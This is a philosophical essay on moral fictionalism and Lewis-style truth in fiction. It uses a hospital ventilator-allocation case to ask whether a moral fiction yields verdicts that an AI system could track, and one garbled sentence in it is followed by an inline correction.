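# Truth in fiction and whether a moral fiction gives verdicts that an AI could track

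## What are moral fictionalism and truth in a fiction?

Moral fictionalism is the view that moral talk is, or should become, a useful make-believe rather than an expression of belief. A moral fictionalist may call torture wrong, teach children not to lie and feel guilty after hurting a friend, and still concede in a philosophical argument that the word "wrong" refers to nothing in reality. *Moral fictionalism* (Nolan, 2012) sets out the standard version, on which many ordinary moral claims are false, yet people do well to go on making and accepting them. The benefits may be social, such as resolving conflicts peacefully, or private, such as help in resisting a harmful temptation.

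Fictionalism is older than its moral branch and covers more subjects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fictionalism* (2007) lists among its forerunners Jeremy Bentham, who thought that many of the entities in ordinary talk were "fictitious", and Hans Vaihinger, who built a philosophy around the phrase "as if". More recently, Hartry Field has argued that mathematics can be useful in science without being true, and Bas van Fraassen that we should accept good scientific theories without believing that they are true. Each of them keeps a way of talking without committing to its literal truth.

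Theories of truth in fiction try to explain which claims are true in a story and why. Many claims are true in a novel even though its author never wrote them down, and many questions about its world have no answer. If morality is also a fiction, these theories should help determine which moral verdicts are true in it and which cases it leaves open.

### Moral error theory

Many moral fictionalists start from moral error theory, the view that moral judgements aim at truth but nothing is really right or wrong, so any claim that something is right or wrong is untrue. Joyce, in *Moral Fictionalism*, compares the error theorist to an atheist. The atheist thinks that believers who speak of God's commands mean what they say but are mistaken, and the error theorist thinks the same of people who speak of duties. A philosopher who holds that "torture is wrong" merely expresses a command, such as "do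 not torture", is not an error theorist, because a command is neither true nor false and so cannot be in error.

The usual argument for error theory concerns the kind of reason that a moral claim implies. A doctor who wants to be home by seven has a reason to leave the hospital on time, and she loses that reason if she stops wanting to be home by then. Philosophers call such reasons hypothetical. But someone who tells her that it is wrong to falsify a patient's record does not take this back when she replies that she does not care about records or patients. The claim implies a categorical reason, one that binds her whatever she wants. Error theorists hold that there are no categorical reasons. John Mackie gave the best-known defence of this view in *Ethics* (1977). According to Hussain's reconstruction in *Error Theory and Fictionalism*, Mackie thought that the concepts of right and wrong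 involve the idea of objective features of the world that issue authoritative commands, and that the basic constituents of the world include no such features.

One can resist the argument at either step. Some philosophers deny that moral claims imply categorical reasons. Moral realists think that such reasons exist but that the sciences are not where to look for them. Fictionalists like Joyce accept both of the error theorist's steps, and only then ask how to go on talking about morality.

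Joyce stresses that the error is limited, so the error theorist can still speak of the best computer, of legal obligations, or of what someone ought to believe given the evidence. He needs some of this talk because he goes on to recommend a practice, and a recommendation rests on reasons. Hussain points out that if every claim about reasons is in error, then it is also untrue that preserving social order is a reason to pretend that murder is wrong, and the fictionalist has no case for the pretence. So the argument works best when it rejects only categorical reasons and keeps the reasons that depend on what people want.

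Denying that anything is wrong does not imply that everything is permissible, though the two are easy to confuse. Joyce imagines an error theorist called David, who does not believe that punching babies is wrong, right or permissible: "He doesn't believe it's morally anything." David is still sickened by the thought and wants the perpetrators dealt with severely, but on non-moral grounds. The error theorist's literal answer to every hard case in ethics is therefore that no positive moral verdict is true, whether the verdict is that an act is required, forbidden or allowed.

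Dockstader (2019), in *Reactionary Moral Fictionalism*, surveys rival answers to the "now what" problem, the question of what error theorists should do with their moral vocabulary. Abolitionists would drop moral talk, as chemists dropped talk of phlogiston, because they think it makes disagreements impossible to settle, props up unequal distributions of power and helps to motivate wars. Conservationists would have error theorists keep their moral beliefs in everyday life. Substitutionists would replace moral claims with less demanding ones that reflect people's desires and preferences. Fictionalists would keep the moral vocabulary but give up the belief. Hussain compares this choice to two others. An inquisitor who concludes that there are no witches should stop hunting them, but adults who stop believing in Santa Claus often keep talking about him, and nobody minds. Morality looks more like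 the witch case because lives depend on it, so fictionalists have to show that it is enough like the Santa Claus case to justify keeping the vocabulary.

Joyce tries to show that the moral pretence is useful by pointing to what moral thinking does for people. It is quick, it leaves less room for self-serving excuses, and it can stop a person from calculating when calculating is dangerous. For example, someone who thinks "that would be stealing" may never begin to talk himself into a small theft by asking whether it would be noticed. Joyce claims only that some people, some of the time, gain something from the pretence, and he admits that this is an empirical matter he has merely gestured at. He expects that people would get on well without moral judgement and even do better in some respects. Dockstader finds the dispute close to intractable, since it requires a cost-benefit comparison with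 a society that does not exist.

### Who pretends, and what a pretender does

The claim that moral talk is, or should become, make-believe combines two views. Revolutionary fictionalists think it should become make-believe. They hold that people now have moral beliefs, that these beliefs are false, and that a pretence should replace them. Joyce defends this view, as do Nolan, West and Restall (2005) in *Moral Fictionalism versus the rest*. Hermeneutic fictionalists think moral talk is already make-believe, and that people who call lying wrong have never quite believed that it is. Mark Kalderon, the main defender of this view about morality, does not rely on error theory. He leaves open whether there are moral facts and argues that moral practice never depended on them.

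One of Kalderon's arguments that accepting a moral claim is not a matter of belief appeals to stubbornness. If it were belief, disagreement with an informed and rational opponent would oblige a person to look again at the grounds, but people in long-running moral disputes, such as the one over abortion, recognise no such obligation. Friend (2008), in *Hermeneutic Moral Fictionalism as an Anti-Realist Strategy*, replies that stubborn people may be ordinary believers who think that their opponents cannot see the force of the reasons. She adds that Kalderon has to attribute a stranger mistake to people than revolutionary fictionalists do. Mackie and Joyce think that ordinary speakers are wrong about metaphysics, on which few of them claim authority, whereas Kalderon must hold that they are wrong about whether they themselves have moral beliefs.

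That objection seems to me-free observers strong, though the revolutionary has a difficulty too.

 

(Correction: the sentence just above came out garbled. It should read: "That objection is a strong one, though the revolutionary has a difficulty too.")

People rely on moral belief to hold strong desires in check, and Hussain doubts that a pretence could do the same. Joyce replies that novels and films move people who know the events never happened, and that a person can become so immersed in moral make-believe that he forgets for long stretches that he is an error theorist. On Joyce's account, he still does not believe in morality, because he would concede its falsity if someone pressed him seriously enough.

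Fictionalists also differ over what a fictionalist does when she utters a moral sentence. Force fictionalists hold that she utters it with its ordinary meaning but does not assert it. Friend, borrowing a term from the philosopher Gideon Rosen, says that she quasi-asserts it, much as an actor on stage says that there is a ghost on the battlements. Content fictionalists hold that she asserts something other than the literal meaning of her words. On their view, when she says "lying is wrong", she means that lying is wrong according to the moral fiction, and that claim can be literally true even if nothing is wrong. Dockstader counts Joyce as a force fictionalist, and Nolan, Restall and West as content fictionalists.

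Joyce objects that the second account confuses telling a story with describing one. A parent who growls "I'll huff and I'll puff" is telling a story, while a critic who reports that the wolf threatens the pigs is describing one. Joyce thinks people who condemn a cruelty are more like the parent. The objection has some weight as an account of how moral talk feels to those who engage in it, but it matters less for which verdicts are correct, because both accounts need a fact about what the story contains. The content fictionalist's assertion is true only if the verdict holds in the fiction. The force fictionalist asserts nothing, but she is playing a game in which some moves are mistakes. If children agree that tree stumps count as bears, a child who points at a stump and says there is no bear there makes a mistake in the game.

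### Truth in a fiction

"Sherlock Holmes was a brilliant detective" is not literally true, because no such man ever lived. But it is the right answer in a quiz, and "Holmes was a plodding policeman" is the wrong one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) presents a common explanation, which goes back to the American philosopher David Lewis. On this view, people who call Holmes a detective are leaving out a prefix such as "in the Holmes stories". Lewis's *Truth in fiction* (1978) gives the general form of the prefix as "in the fiction *f*". With the prefix, the sentence is a literally true claim about the stories, and anyone who has read them can check it.

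A claim can be literally true, true in a fiction, or both. It is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories that Holmes lived in Baker Street, but this is literally untrue. It is literally true that Conan Doyle created Holmes, but this is not true in the stories, where Holmes is a man of flesh and blood. It is true both literally and in the stories that London is the capital of Great Britain.

Some truths in a fiction are explicit: the author states them, as Conan Doyle states that Holmes is a detective. Even these take some interpretation, since a narrator can be unreliable, like Charles Kinbote in Nabokov's *Pale Fire*. Other truths are implicit. Conan Doyle never mentions Holmes's liver, but it is true in the stories that Holmes has one, because he is human in them and nothing in the text suggests an unusual anatomy. Readers infer this by combining the text with ordinary background facts or beliefs.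 Philosophers call a rule for doing so a principle of generation. Lewis's principle appeals to the possible worlds in which someone tells the story as known fact.

Conan Doyle never says how many hairs Holmes has on his head, and general facts about human beings don't determine the number. A real detective in Victorian London had a definite number of hairs on any given morning, even if no one counted them, but for Holmes there is no number for a more patient reader or a more powerful computer to find.

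An error theorist can use the prefix "in the moral fiction" to call moral verdicts correct or incorrect. He thinks "torture is wrong" is literally untrue, but "in the moral fiction, torture is wrong" can be as plainly true as a remark about Sherlock Holmes. The comparison is imperfect because the moral fiction has no author like Conan Doyle, so a community would have to settle its content in some other way. Suppose that a community has done so.

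### The ventilator case

A hospital has a single ventilator, and a patient with poor prospects depends on it. A new patient arrives who also needs it to survive and has better prospects. May the doctor move the ventilator from the first patient to the second?

Let the doctor belong to a community of error theorists who keep up a moral make-believe. Their moral fiction, M, is a toy with two principles:

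1. Killing is wrong.
2. Scarce treatment goes to the patient likeliest to benefit.

Some cases are easy for them. If both patients arrive together and the ventilator is free, it is true in M that the patient with better prospects should have it. If a doctor poisons a patient out of spite, it is true in M that she acts wrongly. Each verdict follows from a principle and undisputed facts, even though M doesn't state it explicitly, much as we can infer that Holmes has a liver because he is human.

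The occupied ventilator case is harder because members of the community disagree about whether withdrawing a ventilator is killing. Some say that the doctor who disconnects the first patient ends a life that would have continued, and that this is killing. Others say that she stops a treatment and the disease kills the patient. They agree about the diagnosis, the machine and the likely course of both illnesses, so no further test will settle the dispute. If withdrawal is not killing, only the second principle applies, and it favours the new patient. If withdrawal is killing, the first principle forbids what the second requires, and M has no rule for ranking them.

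Now suppose that the hospital consults an AI system, and its makers claim that it judges such cases better than doctors do. The claim makes sense for the second principle, which depends on who is most likely to benefit, because a system that predicts survival more accurately than a doctor would apply that principle more accurately. But the community disagrees about what counts as killing, and better predictions would not settle that dispute. If the error theorist is right, no verdict on the case is literally true, so the system cannot be closer to the literal moral truth. It could be closer to what is true in M, if something is true in M about the withdrawal of ventilators. If M contains no answer, it is unclear what judging the case better would mean.

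## Which story is the moral fiction, and what fixes its content?

M's two principles are stipulated, but real fictionalists would need another source for theirs. The moral fiction has no text to consult, whereas readers who disagree about whether Holmes plays the violin can check the books. In *Moral Error Theory*, Lillehammer (2004) argues that this strains the comparison with novels, because what is true in a novel has fairly tight limits, while people can question or reject even the most entrenched moral claims.

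Something other than a text has to fix the content of the moral fiction. It could be a community's existing moral practice, each person's commitments, or the usefulness of one fiction over another.

### Existing practice and personal commitments

A community's moral practice is the nearest thing the moral fiction has to a text. Members teach their children not to lie, blame people who break promises and excuse those who could not help it, and a patient observer could write most of this down. Hermeneutic fictionalists have to look to this practice, since on their view the fiction is whatever people are already pretending. Revolutionary fictionalists can choose a different fiction, but they have a practical reason to choose one close to current morality. Nolan and colleagues expect a community to find it easier to institute a close relative of the moral theories people now use than to make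 up a new one.

But practice settles only what people agree on. Everyone in the ventilator community condemns the doctor who poisons a patient out of spite, so that verdict belongs to their fiction. They disagree about withdrawing an occupied ventilator, and there is no author to say who has the story right. Lillehammer lists similar disputes that persist among apparently reasonable people, over the status of human and animal life, natural habitats, and the claims of ethnic groups to territory. Practice doesn't settle these either, though they are among the questions people most want answered.

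Past agreement is limited evidence of which rule a community follows. Suppose one doctor refuses to poison patients because she thinks she must never cause a death, and her colleague refuses because he thinks he must never intend one. They agree for twenty years, until they face the ventilator case. She says that disconnecting the first patient would cause his death, and he replies that he would be aiming only to save the second. Their past agreement fits both rules equally well, so we cannot tell from it which rule was the community's.

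Someone who thinks practice settles too little of the fiction's content may look to her own convictions. In *Utilitarianism for the Error Theorist*, Jaquet quotes Don Loeb's 1996 prediction that most error theorists would want the principles that best accommodate "their substantive moral concerns". A person who cares about freedom would adopt a fiction in which freedom is good, whether or not it benefited her. Lillehammer defends a similar idea, but as an alternative to pretence. His "constructive relativist" judges acts by some framework of norms without claiming that all reasonable people would accept it, so she can truly say that an act is wrong relative to those norms.

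Personal commitments may answer more hard cases than common practice does, because one person can have a settled view where her community has none. But those answers would hold only in her own fiction. Each of the two doctors would be right according to their own fiction, and neither could accuse the other of getting a shared story wrong. Lillehammer accepts a similar result for his relativist, who gives up the idea that a moral question has a uniquely right answer.

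### Usefulness

Revolutionary fictionalists usually choose a fiction by its usefulness. In *The Myth of Morality* (2001), Joyce took the right moral make-beliefs to be the most useful ones. Nolan and colleagues likewise proposed finding out which fiction would be most useful and using that one. By "useful" they mean useful for what people already want.

Joyce has kept to this view. Joyce (2023), in *Yes to moral fictionalism; no to religious fictionalism*, describes people who reach their non-moral goals better by giving them a "Kantian moral veneer", so that what serves the goals looks like a plain duty. His book *Morality: From Error to Fiction* (2024) allows for revision. Morris (2025), reviewing it in *Morality*, reports that Joyce wants moral principles to end deliberation, but also holds that fictionalists can recalibrate any principle when its usefulness changes. Joyce expects informed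 error theorists to adopt only the aspects of morality they know have good outcomes. He therefore gives a test for a moral code, and the code's content depends on the evidence.

Morris doubts that a principle can keep motivating someone who knows that she may revise it. Freedom to revise also affects a principle's content, because a rule that each person could change whenever it became inconvenient would exclude nothing. Revision therefore has to be occasional and preferably collective, and the content has to stay fixed between revisions.

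Morris also questions whether morality is useful on balance. He cites a 2016 study by Lazar Stankov and Jihyun Lee that compared how much people in different countries emphasise morality in daily life with their attitudes to violence. Eight of the ten countries that emphasised morality least had less favourable attitudes to violence than average, and seven of the ten that emphasised it most had more favourable attitudes. The groups are small, and the correlation might arise because people in violent places have more to moralise about. Stankov and Lee also measured how much people moralise, but a community choosing between two moral codes would need to know how people fare under each, which is much harder to find out.

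The claim that usefulness fixes the fiction's content faces a further difficulty. A publisher may choose a novel because it will sell, but the sales do not make its hero a detective. Similarly, usefulness can give a community a reason to adopt a fiction, but the adoption fixes what is in it. Suppose that the ventilator community has adopted M and an economist proves that a third principle would save lives. She has found a good reason to change M, but the principle was not already in it. A fictionalist could take the stronger view that the moral fiction is whichever fiction would be most useful, whether or not anyone has adopted it. People might then be wrong about most of its content, and even whether "lying is wrong" is true in the fiction would depend on social research that they have not done. Joyce's talk of recalibrating principles better fits the weaker view that adoption fixes the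 content, since people can only recalibrate principles they already have.

### Jaquet's argument for one utilitarian fiction

A fiction can be useful to some people and a burden to others. Jaquet argues that a community of error theorists should adopt the fiction whose general acceptance would maximise overall well-being. This "should" is prudential and applies to people who want to live peacefully with others. He calls the fiction utilitarian, after the theory that an act is right if and only if it maximises overall well-being, but he does not want people to make-believe that theory. People who tried to calculate well-being in daily life would lack the time and would skew the results in their own favour. He quotes the philosopher Krister Bykvist's guess that American commanders who made "utilitarian" calculations in Vietnam often skewed them towards American lives. People might do better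 with simple rules, such as that torture, lying and killing are always wrong. The fiction would consist of whichever rules best promote overall well-being when generally accepted.

His argument has three premises:

1. We should adopt the fiction that rational contractors would choose from behind a veil of ignorance, which hides from each of them who they will be in the real world.
2. These contractors would choose the fiction that maximises their individual expected well-being.
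3. The fiction that does this is the one that maximises overall well-being.

Premise 1 depends on the claim that everyone should make-believe the same fiction. Jaquet imagines Jim, in whose fiction torture is always wrong, and Pam, in whose fiction torture is right when it saves lives. They face a terrorist whose bomb will kill many people unless they torture him. Jim make-believes that they should not torture him, Pam make-believes that they should, and each thinks the other morally corrupt. They kept morality to resolve conflicts peacefully, but it has made this one worse. Jaquet concludes that they would be better off with no moral fiction than with two conflicting ones. If they both accepted that torture is always wrong, they could more easily agree on what to do.

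Disagreement also makes it harder to stay in the pretence. When a vegan argues that eating meat is wrong, an opponent who has run out of replies may fall back on saying that ethics is subjective anyway. Error theorists would do this sooner, because they already think that no moral claim is true. Finally, people with different fictions talk past each other. If a boy pretends that his father is a king and his sister pretends that he is an ogre, "Dad wears a crown" and "Dad never wears a crown" do not conflict, because they belong to different games of pretence.

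These are good reasons to share a fiction, but not to share every part of it. Jim and Pam may agree about lying, theft, promises and nearly all killing. Many people cooperate with neighbours who disagree with them about abortion, which suggests that two overlapping fictions can provide much of the benefit of a single shared one.

Sharing a fiction does not guarantee agreement either. Jaquet expects that people with the same fiction would seldom disagree about moral matters, and that their remaining disputes would plainly concern non-moral facts, such as whether this act of torture would save lives. The ventilator community is a counterexample, because its members share M and agree on every medical fact but still dispute whether withdrawal is killing. They at least have a common subject, as the two children would if both pretended that their father was a king and then quarrelled about whether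 he wore his crown to bed. But the dispute can still turn bitter and tempt people to give up the pretence.

The contractors choose behind a veil of ignorance because people will share a fiction only if each finds it at least minimally attractive. Jaquet remarks that if he were choosing for himself alone, he would pick the fiction in which an act is right if and only if it maximises his own well-being, and that hardly anyone else would want it. The contractors avoid this problem because they know everything about the real world except which position in it they will occupy.

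Loeb's prediction becomes an objection here. Someone who values equality wants a fiction in which equality matters, and she need not care what contractors would pick. Jaquet replies that her concern already counts, because satisfying it is part of her well-being. But it is one ingredient among others, and other people's concerns have the same standing. If there are no moral facts, her concerns track them no better than other people's do, so she cannot expect others to accept a fiction built around her values alone. This reply works against anyone who needs others to join in, but less well against someone who cares more about her cause than about peace with its opponents. Her desires may give her a reason to keep her own fiction, and an error theorist cannot appeal to a categorical reason against it.

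Premise 2 concerns how the contractors choose. If the real world contains n positions, a contractor has a 1/n chance of occupying each. Let W(F, P1) be the well-being of the person in position P1 if people adopt fiction F. A contractor's expected well-being under F is then:

1/n × [W(F, P1) + W(F, P2) + … + W(F, Pn)]

On Jaquet's account of rationality, each contractor picks the fiction for which this figure is highest. He adds that the contractors must set aside their personal values, since otherwise Jim would choose an absolute ban on torture and Pam a qualified one.

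Premise 3 follows by arithmetic. The sum in brackets is overall well-being, which equals n times a contractor's expected well-being, so the fiction that maximizes one also maximizes the other. This assumes n is the same under every fiction. If a fiction's rules about having children changed the size of the population, the fiction with the highest average well-being might not have the highest total.

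The political philosopher John Rawls objected to an earlier argument of this form, in which John Harsanyi used contractors to choose just institutions. Rawls thought that the contractors should not know their chances of occupying each position, and that without this knowledge they would assume the worst. Jaquet illustrates the objection with two institutions. The unequal one gives 100 units of well-being to one position and 20 to the other, and the more equal one gives them 40 and 60. A contractor with an equal chance of either position expects 60 units from the unequal institution and 50 from the other, so she picks the unequal one, which also has the larger total (120 against 100). A contractor who assumes she will get the worst position compares 20 with 40 and picks the more equal institution.

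Jaquet replies that error theorists do not share Rawls's reason for hiding the probabilities from the contractors. Rawls wanted the contractors' choices to fit our moral intuitions, and he thought that contractors who knew the probabilities would choose even slavery if it maximised well-being. But if there are no moral truths, Jaquet argues, our moral intuitions are all deceptive, and we have no straightforward reason to design the contractors' situation around them. Since the contractors know nearly everything else, Jaquet lets them know the probabilities too.

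He may be right about the probabilities, but the same numbers cast doubt on premise 1. Suppose that the person in the worse position would have 30 units without a moral fiction. A fiction that leaves her with 20 has the larger total but makes her worse off, so by Jaquet's own condition she will not join in once the veil lifts and she knows her position. She would join in under the more equal distribution, and so would the other person if he would have less than 40 without a fiction. The fiction that maximises well-being may therefore not be one that real people will share. Intuitions about slavery could matter after all, as evidence of what people will accept.

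Lenman (2023), in *Reasons for pretending and pretend reasons*, rejects the idea of choosing a fiction for a group on non-moral grounds. Somebody has to decide whose preferences count, whether they count equally and whether to add them up, and he thinks these are moral questions. Jaquet has a partial answer. He starts from what individuals want and adds up their preferences only because the contractors don't know their own positions. He also has a prudential reason for including only moral agents among the contractors, since there is no point in making a contract with someone incapable of moral thought. The fiction still includes duties to newborns and animals because most moral agents care about them. But a rich and healthy person who knows her position has no obvious selfish reason to choose as if she did not. Such impartiality looks like a moral demand, and error theorists have given up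 moral demands.

Lenman adds the dilemma that if people have real reasons to follow the chosen code, they can follow it without pretending, and if their reasons are only pretend, they have no real reason to pretend. Joyce's veneer suggests a reply, since someone can have a real, desire-based reason to keep a promise and still fail to act on it when she is tired or tempted, and thinking of the promise as a duty may help her keep it.

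### Which obligations survive

Gerritsen (2022), in *The Second Revolution of Moral Fictionalism*, considers what actual people would gain from a moral fiction, without a veil of ignorance. Joyce recommends keeping moral thought because it serves people's preferences, and Gerritsen argues that the same test must select which moral claims people pretend are true. In *The Myth of Morality*, Joyce asked error theorists to keep only a general framework, which includes claims such as "there are obligations" and "torturing babies to pass the time is always wrong". But some ways of filling in that framework will be more useful than others, and if usefulness is the reason for having a fiction, a fictionalist should choose the most useful one.

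Joyce thinks moral restraint is useful largely because it promotes cooperation. The philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of morality on the same idea and accepted that it leaves out people who cannot offer anything in return. Gerritsen concludes that the most useful fiction would include no obligations to people in other societies, future people or animals, and that obligations to severely disabled people would depend on how much others happened to care about them. The fiction would contain no moral verdicts about any of them, not even that harming them is permissible. Fictionalists would just stop thinking about them in moral terms, as people do not think in moral terms about whether to go for a run.

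One might object that people do care about strangers and animals. Gerritsen replies that people empathise most with those who are familiar or physically present, and much less with large numbers of distant people or with future generations. Some people also help strangers because they believe it is their duty, but fictionalists no longer have that belief.

The argument is strongest for people in the remote future, who can do nothing for anyone now alive. It is weaker for disabled people. Anyone who is now healthy may become severely disabled through accident, illness or age, so they have a reason to want a protective rule, just as they have a reason to buy insurance. That reason does not extend to people disabled from birth, but a simple rule against killing would protect them too, and an exception for people who can never repay a favour would lead to disputes over whether each victim fell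 under it. Foreigners are not always outside cooperation either, since societies trade with each other and can hurt each other. Obligations to the distant poor and to animals look much less secure. So a fiction chosen for individual advantage would probably differ from ordinary morality, though less than Gerritsen suggests. Even this smaller difference is awkward for Joyce, who hoped to show that accepting error theory need not threaten ordinary life.

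The insurance argument also covers the first patient in the ventilator case. He may never cooperate with anyone again, but healthy people know that they could one day be in his position, or be the new patient who needs his ventilator.

### What a useful fiction leaves open

If usefulness decides which story is the moral fiction, the rule about ventilators becomes an empirical matter. Letting doctors move them might save lives, but it might also make people afraid of hospitals or lead families to hide a poor prognosis. Members of the community who have been arguing over the word "killing" could look for evidence of these effects instead. Better forecasts, from an economist or an AI system, would help them choose a fiction, which is a different task from applying the one they have.

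Even with good evidence, the chosen fiction might contain no answer. Jaquet expects its rules to be simple because people have to learn them, remember them and follow them under pressure. A simple rule can settle a strange case. If torture is always wrong in the fiction, then so is torturing a terrorist who has planted a bomb, however many people the bomb will kill. But "killing is always wrong" does not help people who disagree about whether withdrawing a ventilator is killing.

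The community could add a clause about ventilators, but most people would never use it. Intensive-care doctors could manage a longer code and would have more use for one. How much a useful fiction settles therefore depends on how often a kind of case comes up and who has to deal with it. The most useful fiction may well have no rule for a case that arises once in a generation.

Two fictions may also tie for producing the most well-being. Jaquet agrees that the contractors would then be indifferent between them, but he thinks such a tie very unlikely. That is plausible for codes that differ about common matters like lying, but ties are easy to construct for rare cases. One fiction could add to M a rule that doctors may move an occupied ventilator, and another could add a rule that they may not. In a community that never runs short of ventilators, nobody would act on either rule, so both fictions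 would produce the same well-being unless one of the rules comforted or frightened people.

Plain M, with neither rule, does as well. If an extra rule takes any effort to learn, plain M is the most useful of the three, and the fiction gives no verdict on the ventilator. If it takes none, all three tie. The stronger view holds that the moral fiction just is the most useful one, so in a tie it is indeterminate whether the doctor may move the ventilator in the fiction. The community could end the indeterminacy by adopting one of the three, but then its decision would fix the verdict, not the usefulness of the fiction. In a community where shortages occur only once in a few decades, one of the rules may be the most useful, but the difference would probably be too small to measure. People could then go on arguing about the ventilator even though there was an answer, because none of them could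 find it.

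## What does Lewis's theory make true in a moral fiction?

When a community adopts M, M's two principles become explicit truths of the moral fiction. Any verdict on the occupied ventilator could only be an implicit truth, so the community needs a principle of generation to find out whether M contains such a verdict. Lewis proposed several of these principles in 1978, and they are still the usual starting point for work on truth in fiction.

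### Lewis's three analyses

Lewis rejected the view that a claim is true in the Holmes stories if it is true in every possible world (a complete way things could have been) where their plot takes place. García-Carpintero, in *Truth in Fiction Reprised*, gives two reasons why. First, nobody can extract the plot from the text without already knowing what is true in the story. Second, in an objection that comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke, some Victorian detective might by coincidence have done everything Conan Doyle describes, although Conan Doyle had never heard of him. The plot would then have taken place in our own world, yet the stories would still be fiction and the name "Holmes" in them would not refer to that man.

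Lewis's solution takes the act of storytelling into account. A writer of fiction pretends to tell the truth about things he knows, as Conan Doyle pretended to be a doctor named Watson who was publishing his memoirs. In some other possible worlds, a real Watson writes the same words about events he witnessed, and so tells the story, in Lewis's phrase, "as known fact". These are the Holmes worlds, and the corresponding worlds for any fiction f are its f-worlds. Our world is not a Holmes world, even if the stories happen to match real events, because Conan Doyle was only pretending.

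Lewis's simplest proposal, Analysis 0, is that "in the fiction f, φ" is true if and only if the claim φ is true in every f-world. Holmes is a detective in every Holmes world, because Watson knows that he is. But in some Holmes worlds Holmes has only one nostril and Watson never mentions it, and in others Baker Street is nearer to Waterloo than to Paddington. On Analysis 0 it is therefore not true in the stories that Holmes has two nostrils or that he lives nearer to Paddington than to Waterloo. Lewis thought that this might suit people who object to reading anything into a text, but it leaves out much that ordinary readers take for granted. It also makes some odd claims true in fiction, because a necessary truth holds in every possible world. Badura and Berto point out in *Truth in Fiction, Impossible Worlds, and Belief Revision* that Fermat's Last Theorem is true in *Wuthering Heights* on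 this analysis.

Analysis 1 adds the actual world as a background. "In the fiction f, φ" is true if and only if some f-world where φ is true differs less from the actual world, on balance, than does any f-world where φ is not true. So we depart from reality only as far as the story requires. Holmes has two nostrils in the stories because men usually do, and he lives nearer to Paddington than to Waterloo because Baker Street is nearer to Paddington in the real London. Conan Doyle never mentions Inspector Lestrade's blood type. A Holmes world where it is O and a similar one where it is A seem equally close to ours, so it is neither true in the stories that Lestrade's blood is type O nor true that it isn't. But he has some blood type in all of these worlds, so it is true in the stories that he has one.

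Lewis accepted an objection to Analysis 1 that he credited to Carl Gans, who had written about how snakes move. In "The Adventure of the Speckled Band", Holmes concludes that a snake killed its victim after climbing a bell rope. Gans took the snake to be a Russell's viper, which cannot climb a rope. If real zoology is part of the background, Holmes got the case wrong. Badura (2016), in *Truth in Fiction via Non-Standard Belief Revision*, notes that Conan Doyle calls the snake a "swamp adder", and thinks Lewis conceded too quickly, since a world with a slightly unusual snake may be closer to ours than a world where Holmes is mistaken. He is more convinced by the objection that Analysis 1 seems to make every actual fact true in the fiction unless the text excludes it, including facts about the story's future. In Badura and Berto's example, it would be true in the Holmes stories that Donald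 Trump wins the 2016 election.

Analysis 2 replaces the actual world with the beliefs of the community in which the story originated. A belief is overt if nearly everyone in the community holds it and nearly everyone thinks that the others do too. The community's belief worlds are the possible worlds where all its overt beliefs are true. "In the fiction f, φ" is true if and only if, for every belief world w, some f-world where φ is true differs less from w, on balance, than does any f-world where φ is not true. Conan Doyle's contemporaries had no beliefs about the 2016 election, so Trump wins it in some of their belief worlds and not in others, and neither outcome is true in the stories. In a medieval tale, the sun may go round the earth even if the teller never mentions it.

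Analysis 2 imports bad beliefs into a fiction along with outdated ones. Badura and Berto adapt an example from Andrea Bonomi and Sandro Zucchi, in which an opponent of the Nazis living in Nazi Germany writes a novel with a Jewish hero. If it was an overt belief in Nazi Germany that Jews were lesser human beings, then on Analysis 2 the hero is a lesser human being in the novel, whatever its author thought. This is an embarrassing special case for novels, but a moral fiction consists of evaluative claims, so it matters a great deal whose evaluations form the background.

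### The ventilator case under each analysis

M has no narrator like Watson, but Lewis's later *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* (1983) describes a kind of make-believe that does not depend on one. The audience pretends to learn from several storytellers and combines what they say, as a historian combines sources. A tale about a dragon called Scrulch need not mention fire, because other dragon tales in the same game establish that dragons breathe it. Parents, teachers and senior doctors could tell M in the same way. An M-world is then a possible world where these people tell M's two principles as known fact, so both principles are literally true there. According to the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, Lewis later treated moral fictionalists as people who speak under a tacit prefix, with Joyce as his example. But Lewis worked out his analyses for stories, and applying them to M goes beyond anything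 he argued.

Since M does not rank its principles, let each of them state a duty that a weightier duty can override. M-worlds then differ over the occupied ventilator:

- In some, withdrawal is not killing, and the doctor should move the ventilator.
- In some, withdrawal is killing and the duty not to kill weighs more, so she should leave it where it is.
- In some, withdrawal is killing but the duty to the likelier survivor weighs more, so she should move it.

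On Analysis 0, hardly anything about this doctor is true in M. In some M-worlds the first patient has the better prospects, and some have no hospitals. Even when two patients arrive together and the ventilator is free, all that is true in M is the conditional claim that if one of them is likelier to benefit, there is a duty to treat that one. The community would have to write each patient's diagnosis into the fiction to get a verdict about an actual person.

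Analysis 1 determines the diagnoses in M. If the new patient is in fact more likely to survive, then that is also true in M, even if every doctor in the hospital believes otherwise. The case of the free ventilator therefore has a verdict in M, which can depend on medical facts that nobody has discovered yet.

Medical facts do not settle the case of the occupied ventilator, because they are the same in all three kinds of M-world. If moral realism were true, moral facts could settle it. Analysis 1 would import them into M wherever M's own principles ran out, just as it imports the map of London into the Holmes stories. One such fact might be that stopping a ventilator is not killing, or that saving the likelier survivor matters more. On error theory, there are no moral facts to import. All three kinds of M-world differ from reality by containing moral facts, and none seems closer to the actual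 world than the others, so M gives no verdict on the case.

This assumes that the dispute over "killing" is moral, for instance about whether the doctor must answer for the death. It could instead be about what the word means. If the ordinary meaning of "killing" plainly covers stopping a ventilator and half the community has failed to notice, then withdrawal is killing in every M-world, and only the ranking of the two duties remains open. If the meaning is unsettled, then it is also unsettled which principle the community adopted. Part of the trouble would then be indeterminacy rather than silence, and the community could remove that part by defining its terms.

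A further complication is that the actual world has no moral facts. M contains nothing about lying, so an M-world where lying is wrong has a wrong that M doesn't require. It therefore seems to differ more from the actual world than an M-world where lying is not wrong. On Analysis 1 it may then be true in M that lying is not wrong. By the same reasoning lying is not permissible in M either, so people in M would stand to liars as Joyce's David stands to baby-punchers. This does not favor either verdict in the ventilator case, because the doctor has an overriding duty in every kind of M-world, either to move the machine or to leave it. Lewis's own criteria for comparing worlds don't help much either. As Badura lists them, they give priority to avoiding widespread violations of natural law and then to matching particular events, and they include no instruction for counting moral facts.

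Analysis 2 looks more promising, because people can agree about ventilators even if there are no moral facts. But M's community consists of error theorists, who may overtly believe that nothing is right or wrong. Their belief worlds would then contain no moral facts either. To get moral verdicts from Analysis 2, a fictionalist has to change the background. She could use the overt beliefs of an earlier community that still believed in morality, since revolutionary fictionalists think that the moral story began among believers. But the story would then include whatever prejudices that community shared, as in the Nazi example. It is better to use what the present community overtly accepts in its make-believe.

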